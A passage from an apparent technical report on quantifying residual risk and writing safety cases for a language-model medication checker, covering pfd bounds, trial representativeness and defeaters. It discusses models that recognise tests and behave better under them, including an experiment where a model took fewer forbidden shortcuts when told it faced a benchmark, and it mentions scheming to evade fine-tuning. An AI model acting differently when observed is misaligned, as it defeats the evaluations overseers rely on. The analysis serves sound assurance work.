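The remaining position is that analysts should ask whether a separate category is useful, rather than whether learned behaviour is really a distinct kind of uncertainty. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen held that the categories of chance and lack of knowledge belong to the analyst's model, and if that is true of every category, usefulness is all that analysts can ask about. Nuclear engineers already reason this way when they class unrecognised omissions as epistemic but still handle them separately. The answer may also vary with the job, because an analyst calculating a pfd wants few categories with clear rules, while someone drawing up a hazard checklist may want a heading that reminds people to ask about test recognition.

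Almost any label can seem useful to the person who proposed it, so this position needs a test that could show the label isn't useful. For example, two groups of safety engineers could assess the same medication system, with problems planted in it, and only one group would have "learned behaviour" as a separate heading. If that group found more of the planted problems, such as test recognition or a change that called for a full retest, that would be a good reason to keep the heading. If they put every problem with the model under it and stopped asking about the data or the requirements, the heading would be harmful.

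## Calculating residual risk when tests may not represent use

The hospital has to estimate how many dangerous orders will get past the model, however it classifies its doubts. This is difficult because some hazards may be unlisted and the model may recognise when it is being tested. Either could make the trial unrepresentative of the wards, and a longer trial would not fix that. The calculation therefore starts with the estimate the trial would support if it represented the wards, then allows for the chance that it doesn't.

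### A trial without misses

Suppose the supplier has improved the model, and it now catches every dangerous order in a trial. Its pfd may still be above zero, because the trial may simply not have included an order that it misses. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the pfd before the trial. The simplest prior is uniform, meaning that every pfd from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, like the biases of the bent coin. If the pfd is $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ successes, the probability that the pfd exceeds $y$ is therefore

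$$\frac{\int_y^1(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1(1-p)^n\,dp}=(1-y)^{n+1}.$$

For $y=0.001$, this first drops below 1% at $n=4{,}602$, since $0.999^{4603}$ is just under 0.01. So 4,602 demands without failure give 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the rule of thumb that each tenfold reduction in the claimed pfd requires ten times as many failure-free demands. At 2,000 dangerous orders a year, the hospital would need more than two years of failure-free orders to claim a pfd below 1 in 1,000, and 23 years for 1 in 10,000.

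The uniform prior can be optimistic, even though it gives even odds that the system fails more than half the time. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares it with a more cautious approach, in which the assessor states only how likely the pfd is to lie in each of three ranges and assumes the least favourable distribution within them. With the uniform prior, 4,602 successes are enough to give a 99% chance that the software will handle its next 46 demands. A cautious assessor whose three probabilities match the uniform prior needs between about 39,000 and 47,000 successes, depending on where the ranges begin and end. Much of the apparent strength of the 4,602 successes therefore comes from assuming that belief is spread evenly within each range.

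### Conditions behind the 99%

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) uses the same 4,602 demands as an example and assumes two of Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions, that the inputs are representative and that every failure is detected. The hospital trial does not meet the second condition if the pharmacists who judge the orders miss the same danger as the model, because the trial then records no miss.

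Ladkin doubts that engineers can meet the first condition for an operating system. Each run from start-up to shutdown counts as one input, and runs hardly ever repeat, so Ladkin finds it implausible that future inputs would match the recorded ones. But inputs don't have to repeat, which matters for language models too because no two patient records are identical. An opinion poll can be accurate without asking any voter twice, as long as the pollster samples at random from the people who will vote. The hospital likewise needs trial orders and future orders to come from the same distribution, which is itself hard to achieve.

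The system must also stay the same. Littlewood recommends treating a repaired program as a new one, because a bad repair could make it worse by any amount. Salako and Muhammad describe a stricter rule from Littlewood and Wright for some cases, where the assessor counts the failure and assumes that the repair changed nothing. One failure then raises the total number of demands needed for the same claim from 4,602 to 9,229. It seems unwise to give a retrained language model any credit for its old successes, since retraining may have changed its response to orders that it used to catch.

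The formula also assumes that the results are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who suspects that they are not. If each success guaranteed the next, a system would pass every test after its first success, even if its pfd were high. A very long run of successes can therefore suggest dependence, and confidence in the pfd may eventually fall. Confidence does not fall in this way if the system might have no faults at all, which is reasonable to believe about a simple reactor protection system but hard to believe about a language model. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, think a perfect machine-learning model is unlikely for any real application, because failures are too easy to find. The hospital can reduce the problem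 by drawing trial orders from many doctors, wards and months instead of using batches of near copies.

### How doubt enters the sum

Engineers sometimes allow for doubt by claiming less than they believe. Bishop and colleagues describe an expert who is 99% confident that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.00001, and therefore treats a pfd below 0.001 as certain. They ask whether this is justified when the expert can state only one limit and one degree of confidence in it.

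Let $y$ be the claimed limit and $x$ the probability that the pfd exceeds it. In the least favourable case, the pfd is exactly $y$ if the claim is true, and the system fails every time if the claim is false. The chance of failure on a random demand is then at most

$$(1-x)\,y+x\cdot 1=x+y-xy.$$

With $y=0.00001$ and $x=0.01$, this is about 0.01, ten times worse than the 0.001 that the engineer wanted to treat as certain. Nearly all of it comes from the doubt, $x$, so a stricter claim held with the same confidence would hardly reduce it. An expert who claims a pfd below 0.0001 would have to be 99.91% confident before anyone could safely use 0.001 in a wider calculation.

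Bishop and colleagues consider this bound too conservative to be useful on its own. Passed tests lower it quickly, because a system that always fails could not have passed any. For example, an expert who is 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.0005 starts with a bound of about 0.0105, which falls to about 0.0006 after 50 failure-free demands. But if those demands don't represent use, they cannot rule out a system that passes in the trial and fails on the wards, so the original bound still applies.

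### Sizewell B

The Sizewell B safety case shows how the doubt can get lost. Its claim for the main protection software moved from 0.0001 to 0.001. The reactor has a primary protection system with about 100,000 lines of software and a much simpler, hard-wired secondary system. The weaker claim of 0.001 was acceptable partly because the secondary system could support a stronger claim.

According to Bishop and colleagues, it was never clear how confident the assessors were in 0.001, how confident the regulator needed them to be, or what happened to the remaining doubt. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that people were reasonably confident in 0.0001, so 0.001 was cautious enough to treat as true. By the formula above, that would have required 99.91% confidence in 0.0001, unless representative tests had already narrowed the possibilities.

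Representative tests came only after the reactor had its licence. Bishop and colleagues report that the tests supported a probability of failure per demand of 0.001 with high confidence. Littlewood, one of those colleagues, had earlier linked the same tests to the 46,000 failure-free demands needed to support 0.0001. Either result would have met the revised requirement. The requirement could be revised because a second, very different system could provide part of the protection. Using a second system in this way is also the most promising way to reduce the hospital's bound.

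### Adding 5% doubt about the trial

Suppose the improved model has caught 4,602 dangerous orders in a row. If the trial represents the wards, there is a 1% doubt that the pfd is below 0.001. The safety team also thinks there is a 5% chance that the trial does not represent the wards, and in that case it gives the claim no credit. The total doubt is

$$0.05+0.95\times0.01=0.0595,$$

and the bound is $0.0595+0.001-0.0595\times0.001$, or about 0.060. That is an average of about 121 missed orders a year, compared with 2 for a pfd of 0.001. Unlimited testing of the same kind could not bring the bound below 0.05, because it would leave the 5% untouched.

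The 121 averages a 94% chance of about 2 misses a year with a 6% chance that the model misses all 2,000, so nobody expects the actual number to be near 121. The bound is a little loose because it uses only one point from the trial's result. With the full uniform prior, a representative trial of 4,602 successes gives a 1 in 4,604 chance that the model misses the next dangerous order. The overall figure would then be about 0.0502, with almost all of it still coming from the 5%.

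In practice, somebody would stop many of the orders that the model missed. Suppose independent checks by pharmacists and nurses stop at least nine in ten dangerous orders even when the model flags nothing. If a failure now means that a dangerous order gets past the model and these checks, the pfd cannot exceed 0.1, and the bound becomes

$$0.9405\times0.001+0.0595\times0.1\approx0.0069,$$

or about 14 orders a year. (Multiplying 0.060 by 0.1 would give a slightly lower figure, but it would assume that the checks also stop nine in ten of the few orders missed by a model that is working well. Those may be the hardest orders for everyone.)

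This cap reduces the bound more than any amount of further testing could, so it needs its own evidence. Records from before the hospital adopted the model show what nurses caught when they expected no electronic warning, but nurses may check less carefully once they are used to the model's alerts. Whatever made the trial misleading, such as an old approval note, could also defeat the human checks. If the checks stop only half of the dangerous orders, the bound is about 0.031, and if they stop none, it returns to 0.060. The hospital could stage dangerous orders in a training ward with the model's alerts switched off, although staff who know about the exercise may be unusually careful.

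A simple technical backup may be easier to justify. Littlewood suggests pairing a complicated system with one that is simple enough to have no faults. If the complicated system has a pfd of 0.0001, the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, and the two are independent, the pair's pfd is at most one in a million. The hospital's old dose checker could be the backup for doses above a fixed maximum, but it could not help with dangers that only someone reading the rest of the record would notice.

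### What each term covers

The terms in the hospital's calculation correspond fairly well to the familiar kinds of uncertainty.

| Term | Value | What it covers | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed pfd | 0.001 | Chance: which orders arrive, and random draws in the model's answers | A better model |
| Doubt left by a limited trial | 0.01 | Lack of knowledge about a rate | More orders of the same kind |
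| Doubt that the trial represents use | 0.05 | Unlisted hazards, test recognition, unnoticed changes on the wards | Silent running on real orders, a wider search for hazards |
| Highest pfd if the claim is false | 1, or 0.1 with the cap | Ignorance of how bad the model could be | Independent safeguards |

Specification uncertainty has no term of its own, because the hospital has to decide what counts as dangerous before it can count successes.

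Test recognition therefore does not require a new term in the calculation. The 5% covers both it and older worries, such as a trial confined to adult wards. However, a reader who sees only "0.05" cannot tell which worry it reflects, and the remedies differ. The team could report 3% for unlisted hazards and 2% for test recognition, although it may have little basis for the split.

Bishop and colleagues say that doubt about assumptions is generally harder to quantify than doubt from a limited number of tests, and that it will probably require expert judgement. The best-placed expert would have a record of how earlier trial results compared with results in use. Suppose a supplier has installed similar models in 40 hospitals, and in two of them the miss rate on the wards was far above the trial's. Then 5% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that the same will happen at the next hospital.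 A single hospital has no such record, and a supplier benefits from a low figure, so it would be better for a regulator or a group of hospitals to keep the record. A developer testing for rare and dangerous behaviour is in a worse position, because there may be no cases from real use to compare with the tests.

For ordinary software, engineers can sometimes calculate how a change in use affects risk instead of treating it as an unknown. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, starts with a worst-case limit on the failures that could remain after testing and adjusts it by how often each segment of code runs. In one example, a program runs an opening segment and then one of two branches, all equally long. If tests take one branch 99% of the time and real use divides evenly between the two, the limit rises about 17-fold. The limit would not rise if the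 tests had divided evenly, even if real use favoured one branch.

Bishop's method assumes that each fault sits in a single segment of code. A language model has no corresponding segments for the team to count. The hospital can make a cruder adjustment by kind of order, as in the earlier calculation for unit mix-ups on the children's ward, but only for kinds that somebody has thought to separate. Because the model is opaque, some of the difference between trial and use that an engineer could calculate for written code has to be included in the 5%.

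### Is the 5% invented?

The 5% is a guess, but leaving it out amounts to using zero, which is also a guess and almost certainly a worse one. Combining the 5% with the 4,602 successes, which are data, could still make it look scientific. That is a reasonable objection, especially since the guess determines nearly all of the result.

The team can use an interval instead of a single number. Salako and Muhammad similarly suggest replacing exact probabilities in the assessor's prior with ranges. If the experts can agree only that the doubt about the trial lies between 1% and 20%, the bound lies between about 0.021 and 0.209. With human checks that cap the pfd at 0.1, the bound lies between about 0.003 and 0.022, or 6 to 43 orders a year. The experts would not need to settle their disagreement if the hospital had already decided that it could accept 50 orders a year, but they would if it could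 accept only 20.

Evidence theory can also avoid false precision, by letting an analyst assign weight to a group of outcomes without dividing it among them. Gansch and Adee use it for their camera, which classifies objects on the road. When the object is a car, they give a weight of 0.9 to "car", 0.005 to "pedestrian", 0.045 to "none" and 0.05 to "car or pedestrian". The last weight represents the analysts' ignorance of how well the camera performs, since the camera cannot report "car or pedestrian". The probability that the camera correctly reports a car therefore lies between 0.9 and 0.95.

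The hospital could give a weight of 0.9405 to "the pfd is at most 0.001" and leave 0.0595 uncommitted. The chance of missing a random dangerous order then lies between 0 and 0.060. The upper end is the same as the bound from Bishop and colleagues, because both methods assume the worst about whatever the evidence leaves open. Evidence theory makes it clearer that the doubt is ignorance and not evidence that the model fails, but it does not help anyone choose the 0.0595.

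The team could also give no number, report only the trial's result and conditions, and list the doubt about the trial as an open objection in the safety case. This is honest when nobody has a basis for a figure, but it is awkward for anyone adding up risks from several systems, who may treat the missing figure as zero.

It may be more useful to ask how much doubt about the trial the hospital can accept. Suppose it could accept a bound of 0.01, or 20 orders a year, and has good evidence for the cap of 0.1. It could then accept up to 8% doubt about the trial. Experts who cannot choose between 2% and 5% may still agree that the doubt is below 8%. Without the cap, the bound would exceed 0.01 even if there were no doubt about the trial, because of the 1% doubt left by the limited number of orders.

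### Conformal prediction

Newer statistical methods can get more from test data, but they still need some connection between the tests and use. Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to a model's scores without requiring the team to know how the model works. Suppose a model gives each order a danger score, and the team collects 999 orders that pharmacists have judged dangerous, ranks them by score and sets the alert threshold at the fifth-lowest score. If the next dangerous order comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The model fails to flag it only if it ranks in the bottom five, so the chance of a miss is at most 5 in 1,000.

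The method suits foundation models because it works even if the scores are badly calibrated or impossible to explain. A poor model causes more false alarms because the team has to set a low threshold. The method requires exchangeability, which means that the old and new orders would be equally probable in any sequence, and opening a new children's ward breaks this condition.

The guarantee is also an average over the sets of 999 orders that the team might have collected. With one particular set, the true miss rate could easily be between about 0.2% and 1.0%. The guarantee also averages over kinds of order, so the model could miss far more than 5 in 1,000 unit mix-ups while meeting the overall limit. The team can set a separate threshold for unit mix-ups if it has enough examples, but it again has to know which kinds of order to separate.

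### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed using such bounds in hazard calculations. In the form they describe, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true error}\le\text{training error}+f(H,D,\delta),$$

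where $H$ is the set of models that training could have produced, $D$ is the training data and $f$ is an allowance that usually grows with the complexity of the models. Bensalem and colleagues explain why this is attractive. If every wrong answer counts as one error and the operational profile sets the weights, the true error is the pfd.

When Kaindl and Kramer wrote, the bounds for deep networks were still wrong by orders of magnitude, although they helped to rank models. The later paper *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds for language models whose size and training data grow together, and shows that the bounds become tighter as the models grow. But these bounds concern the pretraining objective, predicting the next piece of text. A model could do that very well on average and still miss one in 20 unit mix-ups.

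Fresh test orders are more useful to the hospital once the model is finished. The calculation with 4,602 successes needs no allowance for complexity, because nobody used those orders to choose the model. Both approaches assume that new data come from the same distribution as the old. Kaindl and Kramer recommend training on extra "edge cases" when the bound is too weak, but acknowledge that this can break the assumption.

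Bensalem and colleagues conclude that existing methods of verifying and testing learned components cannot provide the guarantees that safety-critical systems need. They propose a monitor that compares each new input with recorded examples of good and bad behaviour, accepting the model's decision if the input is close to good examples and rejecting it if the input is close to bad ones. They hope to prove that the error is small for inputs the monitor can classify with confidence, but they leave part of the derivation to future work. A monitor that rejected every decision would make the model safe but useless, so the hospital would have to check how many orders the monitor passed back to the pharmacist.

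### Extrapolating to rare failures

A language model that samples its words may fail on an order only once in 10,000 runs, so a single success says little about that order. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast failures that a test has not yet produced. They estimate the probability that each test request leads to an unwanted output, and then study the highest of these probabilities. If one request in $n$ has a probability of at least $Q(n)$, they find that roughly

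$$-\ln Q(n)=c\,n^{-k}$$

for large $n$, where $c$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten highest values in the test.

Suppose that one dangerous order in 100 has at least a 1% chance of being missed, and one in 1,000 has at least a 5% chance. The logarithm of this chance shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in $n$, so the formula predicts that one order in 10,000 has at least a 14% chance, and one in 100,000 at least a 28% chance. The hospital would learn that a few orders are much riskier than any in its trial.

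Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of how models would respond to requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a factor of ten either way is a wide margin for a safety case. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and real requests come from the same distribution. This was true by design in their experiments, because a language model wrote all the requests from the same instructions.

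Estimating such small probabilities normally takes many runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number by shifting the model's internal activations towards harmful answers, sampling from this deliberately unsafe version and then correcting for the change. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

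They also found that rewording a request without changing its meaning can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the estimated chance from below one in a million to 19% for a model called Phi-4. If wording has an at all similar effect on medication orders, the trial has to reproduce the way doctors actually write them as well as the mixture of drugs and doses.

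Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst risk among unseen requests using a random 30% of their reworded requests. This test was fairly easy because the random split probably put different wordings of the same request in both groups. Their method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a supplier may have but a hospital usually doesn't. Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes affect the estimates. The models tested were fairly small and answered single questions without extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to agents on long tasks.

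### Updates and recognised tests

A model update and test recognition affect each method differently.

| Method | After a model update | If the model recognises tests |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-free trial | The count starts again from zero | The result describes the model's behaviour in trials |
| Conformal prediction | The team has to set a new threshold | If dangerous orders score higher in trials than in use, the threshold is too high and the model misses more |
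| Generalisation bound | The supplier needs a new bound, and further training on selected data may break its conditions | The bound does not cover inputs that differ from the training data in the relevant clues |
| Extrapolation to rare failures | The team has to estimate new probabilities and fit a new curve | The curve extends the good behaviour seen in tests to far more requests |

Updates are a problem mostly because retesting takes time. At 2,000 dangerous orders a year, a trial on new orders takes more than two years, and the supplier may replace the model several times before it ends. The hospital can instead keep the 4,602 orders and run each new version on them, which might take an afternoon. That renews the evidence about sampling, but the stored orders gradually stop representing the wards. They also lose their value if the supplier uses them to train or select new versions, because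 good results may then be specific to those orders.

Test recognition is harder to allow for because nobody has a good estimate of how large its effect is. In the small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 took about a fifth as many forbidden shortcuts when the prompt included the line about a benchmark. If the hospital's model missed five times as many orders in use as in trials, a pfd of 0.001 would become 0.005, or 10 misses a year instead of 2. That is far fewer than in the worst case, in which the model misses everything. But the same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, so the factor may change with every version. The hospital could measure its own factor by giving the model the same real orders twice, once in the trial format and once exactly as they would arrive from the ward.

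## Writing a safety argument that states its doubts

By the earlier calculation, at most about 14 dangerous orders a year should get past both the model and the human checks. That figure depends mainly on a 5% guess about the trial and on nurses staying alert. The written argument has to make this clear, because readers can't tell it from the figure alone. Engineers use the term assurance uncertainty for a lack of confidence that a safety argument is complete and valid. It is separate from doubt about the model, since the safety argument for a good model can still be bad.

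### Assumptions and defeaters

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through a hypothetical claim by an AI developer that it would detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims, about detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the model down, support this one. Even if all three are true, the seven-day claim follows only if staff carry out the steps one after another without delay. Barrett and colleagues write this condition into the argument as a "side-claim", so a reviewer can ask whether it would hold if an attack were discovered on a Friday evening.

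Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types of defeater, or specific reason for doubt. Suppose the developer cites a successful drill as evidence for its claim about shutting the model down.

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a real shutdown last year that took four days.
- An undermining defeater concerns the quality of the evidence. For example, nobody wrote the report on the drill until a month later.
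- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. The drill may have gone exactly as reported, but the staff knew it was a drill and that the company would lose no money.

Knowing the type of doubt helps in choosing a response. Documenting the drill better would deal with the late report, but the staff would still know it was a drill. A trial has the same weakness if the model can recognise it as a trial.

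### Confidence in each step

According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Kelly, 2026), the American standard UL 4600 counts an argument as valid if evidence supports every claim and factual, objective data support the evidence. An argument can meet this standard without showing how strongly the evidence supports each claim. For example, the hospital's trial produced factual, objective data about adult wards, but those data are weak evidence for claims about children.

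Engineers can deal with this by attaching a separate statement of confidence to each link in the argument, at what they call an assurance claim point. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) does this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables connected by probabilities. The network's variables include how appropriate the data are, how robust the model is and how much the tests cover. To judge whether the data are complete, a team identifies the scenarios relevant to the safety goal and then measures how well the data cover them. A scenario that nobody identified, such as the old approval note, would not lower the score.

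Extra evidence is not always worth collecting. Barrett and colleagues give a formula for how much a second piece of evidence adds to confidence in a claim. In words, it amounts to

$$\text{new confidence}=\text{old confidence}\times\frac{\text{chance of the new evidence if the claim is true}}{\text{chance of the new evidence overall}},$$

where both chances take the first piece of evidence into account. The gain is largest when the new evidence would be surprising given the first piece alone but unsurprising if the claim is also true. Suppose the hospital is 94% confident after its trial that the model works as claimed on the wards. It could run a second trial of the same kind. The model would pass with a probability of 99% if the claim is true and 98% if it is false, because whatever misled the team the first time would mislead them again. A pass then raises confidence from 94.0% to 94.1%.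 Or the hospital could run the model silently on real orders for several months, which the model would pass with a probability of 95% if the claim is true and only 10% if it is false. A pass then raises confidence to 99.3%.

Confidence also changes after the hospital starts using the model. Kelly updates it during operation with subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, adding up to 1. In a common version, $r$ observations for a claim and $s$ against it give

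$$\text{belief}=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad \text{disbelief}=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad \text{uncertainty}=\frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

If nurses stop 9 of 10 dangerous orders that the model missed, belief that they will stop the next one is 0.75 and uncertainty is 0.17. If they stop 90 of 100, belief is 0.88 and uncertainty is 0.02. The proportion is the same, but the uncertainty value shows the reader how much evidence supports it. The formula still treats every observation as relevant, so the safety team has to notice if the nurses' working conditions change.

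### Assurance 2.0

Barrett and colleagues based their study on Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's three-stage method for building a safety case. The team first writes a positive case, in which each step follows logically from the claims and side-claims below it and strong evidence supports the lowest claims. It then searches for defeaters and tries to resolve them. Finally, it records the doubts that remain and decides whether they are small enough to accept. The aim is an "indefeasible" justification, in which no credible remaining doubt could change the decision.

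Under this method, if the team can neither confirm nor refute a defeater, the claim it concerns counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. One unanswered objection to a detail can therefore leave the main claim without support. The team can change the system, narrow the claim or, if the doubt is minor, explicitly accept it as residual.

People who write a safety case for their own product tend to look for reasons it is safe. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend three rounds of criticism, by the team, by colleagues who did not work on the case, and by outsiders. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of accidental launch. They compare the process to a trial, in which the biases of prosecution and defence roughly cancel out. For this to work, both sides need access to the facts, and an outside reviewer of an AI model usually depends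 on the developer for that access.

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater only restores the confidence people had before anyone raised it, or also adds some because the claim has survived a challenge. The second view seems reasonable if the challenge was hard to meet, but it would also let a team gain confidence by inventing weak objections and refuting them.

### Fifty simulated experts

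Some claims concern what people will do, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model. No test can settle that in advance, so someone has to estimate a probability. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles such as "Economist - Macroeconomics". The instances answered for up to five rounds, and the process stopped early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. In the final estimate, Barrett and colleagues gave more weight to instances whose answers had changed little between rounds.

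They first tried the method on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all about events after the model's training data ended. The simulated panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities matched the observed frequencies more closely, even though the humans could use more recent news. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered "40%" every time would be perfectly calibrated.

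The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters from a safety case template by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%. Those seven included the objections that developers have reasons not to shut a model down and that serious attacks may stay undisclosed. The panel gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme and so get around fine-tuning. Over ten repetitions, the estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points.

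Barrett and colleagues value this consistency because it lets others reproduce the result. But the 50 "experts" are copies of one model and probably share its mistakes, so their consistency isn't good evidence of accuracy. If their errors were as strongly correlated as those of the identical agents in the prediction-market study, the 50 would provide about as much evidence as 1.5 independent experts. A developer could still use the panel to find out which objections a human expert needs to review.

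### When small doubts add up

Assurance 2.0 can combine the probabilities of the lowest claims into one for the main claim. Barrett and colleagues illustrate this with probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three claims about detection, revision and shutdown. If the claims are independent and the side-claim is certain, the probability that all three hold is

$$0.6\times0.9\times0.8=0.432.$$

A more cautious method adds up the doubts (0.4, 0.1 and 0.2) and subtracts the total from 1, which gives 0.3. The sum is exact only when no two of the doubts can be true together. Otherwise it overstates the doubt, so subtracting it from 1 gives a safe lower limit on confidence. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly say that the sum is exact when the doubts are independent.

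Under either method, confidence drops sharply as an argument gets longer. For a fragment with seven parts, Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each part, since $0.993^7\approx0.95$. They doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% for claims about future events, and a full safety case has far more than seven parts. This calculation assumes that every part must hold. If a developer had two independent arguments for the same claim, each 90% likely to be sound, there would be a 99% chance that at least one was sound. But independent arguments are hard to find, because both may rely on the same tests.

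Practitioners are sceptical of numerical confidence too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed it negatively, one viewed it positively and the rest were neutral or unclear. They also cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who found that some proposed methods could give implausible results and that the methods' inventors usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them. Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values from their own method. They recommend using the values to compare two versions of an argument, or to find where more work would help most.

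Barrett and colleagues still recommend the exercise because it makes a team examine each part. To decide which defeater to tackle first, they consider how likely it is to be correct, how much it would reduce confidence, whether it would break the logic and how much work it would take to resolve. On that basis, the hospital should deal with doubt about the trial long before it collects more trial orders.

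The hospital's calculation is also of a different type, because it estimates how often dangerous orders get through and includes doubt about the trial as a term in the sum. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest this approach when the goal is a probability for the system. The safety case then has to justify that probability as one of its explicit claims, instead of having someone grade the finished argument from outside.

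### Causal models and repeated revision

A list of assumptions does not show how they affect one another. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* proposes a formal model of the conditions under which a system can operate safely, covering its environment, context and internal state. The model combines fixed rules, probabilities and causes, and a computer can check it. It is meant to trace hazards to their causes, derive safety requirements and refine them as the context changes. The worked examples come from automated driving, but the method should apply in any field. It is also meant to help close the semantic gap that Burton and colleagues described.

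A structural causal model specifies how each variable depends on its direct causes, so an analyst can work out what would happen if someone changed a variable. In the earlier example, the old approval note appears with 1 in 20 dangerous orders, and the model misses half of the dangerous orders with a note and 0.6% of those without one. Suppose that the human checks also fail on half of the orders with a note, because staff believe it, and on a tenth of the rest.

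An analyst who treats the model and the human checks as independent would multiply their average failure rates, 0.0307 and 0.12, and expect about 7 dangerous orders a year to get past both. But the note affects both, so the correct figure is

$$0.95\times0.006\times0.1+0.05\times0.5\times0.5\approx0.0131,$$

or about 26 a year. The same causal model gives the effect of a repair. If the supplier removes the note from the text that the language model reads, but staff still see it, the number falls to about 1.4.

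After every surprising miss, the team can ask which cause its diagram lacks, add it, and check which claims in the safety case depend on it. This makes the diagram more complete but can't show that no cause is missing, and the first version of the diagram would not have included the note. The proposal also assumes that the AI model will still have weaknesses after the analysis, and relies on monitoring during use to counteract them.

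### Limiting the claim

A safety case is easier to defend when its claims are weaker. Barrett and colleagues contrast the strong claim that a system poses no risk of cyberattack with the weaker claim that the harm is unlikely to exceed a stated amount. Nobody is likely to have much confidence in the strong claim, but good evidence might support the weaker one. An operational design domain also weakens a claim, by limiting the conditions it covers. The hospital could claim only that the model works for adult inpatients, with typed orders, in wards where a pharmacist is on duty.

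*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends describing what lies inside the system's boundary, what belongs to its environment, what is out of scope and how the system could change while the claim applies. In its example, a fictional company called RobotCorp assures its own configuration of an AI coding agent and treats the underlying Gemini 2.5 agent as part of the environment. The hospital could likewise cover its own instructions, permissions and software checks. The claim would then lapse when the supplier changes the underlying model, and the hospital should state this in the safety case.

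A stated limit is useful only if something enforces it. Software can read a patient's date of birth and send every child's order straight to a pharmacist. Excluding "records that contain misleading remarks" is much harder, because recognising them requires the kind of judgement that the hospital wants to check.

General-purpose models make this worse. Their input is mostly free text, which has no natural boundary between familiar and unfamiliar cases. Conditions that no engineer would think to list, such as a missing space before "mcg", may also affect a model. Users also find new tasks. A doctor with a general assistant open may ask it about a child's dose even if the hospital approved it only for writing letters. Some developers' claims have no such limits. The UK AI Security Institute's template includes the claim that a model would not help conventional cyberattackers "in any realistic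 setting even absent safeguards". A developer that publishes a model's weights may need a claim that broad, because it cannot control where people use the model.

Narrowing the domain also leaves risks outside the safety claim. Barrett and colleagues propose a category of "contextual doubt" for outside conditions that affect safety but are beyond the developer's control. Staff shortages at the hospital would be an example. If a ward has no pharmacist one night, the claim does not cover that night, but the ward still has patients. The safety case therefore needs a plan for what happens outside the domain, such as returning to the old dose checker.

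### The dispute over developers' safety cases

Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for frontier AI mostly argue that a system is safe to release because its developer found no serious problem in testing. In other industries, a safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the owner retires the system. They want AI safety cases to cover choices such as altering the training data to limit a model's knowledge of chemical or biological weapons. Before anyone builds a new type of model, managers might also ask whether its reasoning would be harder to read.

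Feakins and colleagues single out a framework by Clymer and colleagues that applies to a "deployment window" and focuses on deployment decisions. They also criticise Hilton and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, for proposing separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because this would divide decisions that affect one another. Hilton and colleagues also implied that arguments from organisational culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think the opposite may be true, because a more capable and opaque system depends more on the care of the people around it. They worry more broadly about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a form that people fill in to approve a decision they have already made.

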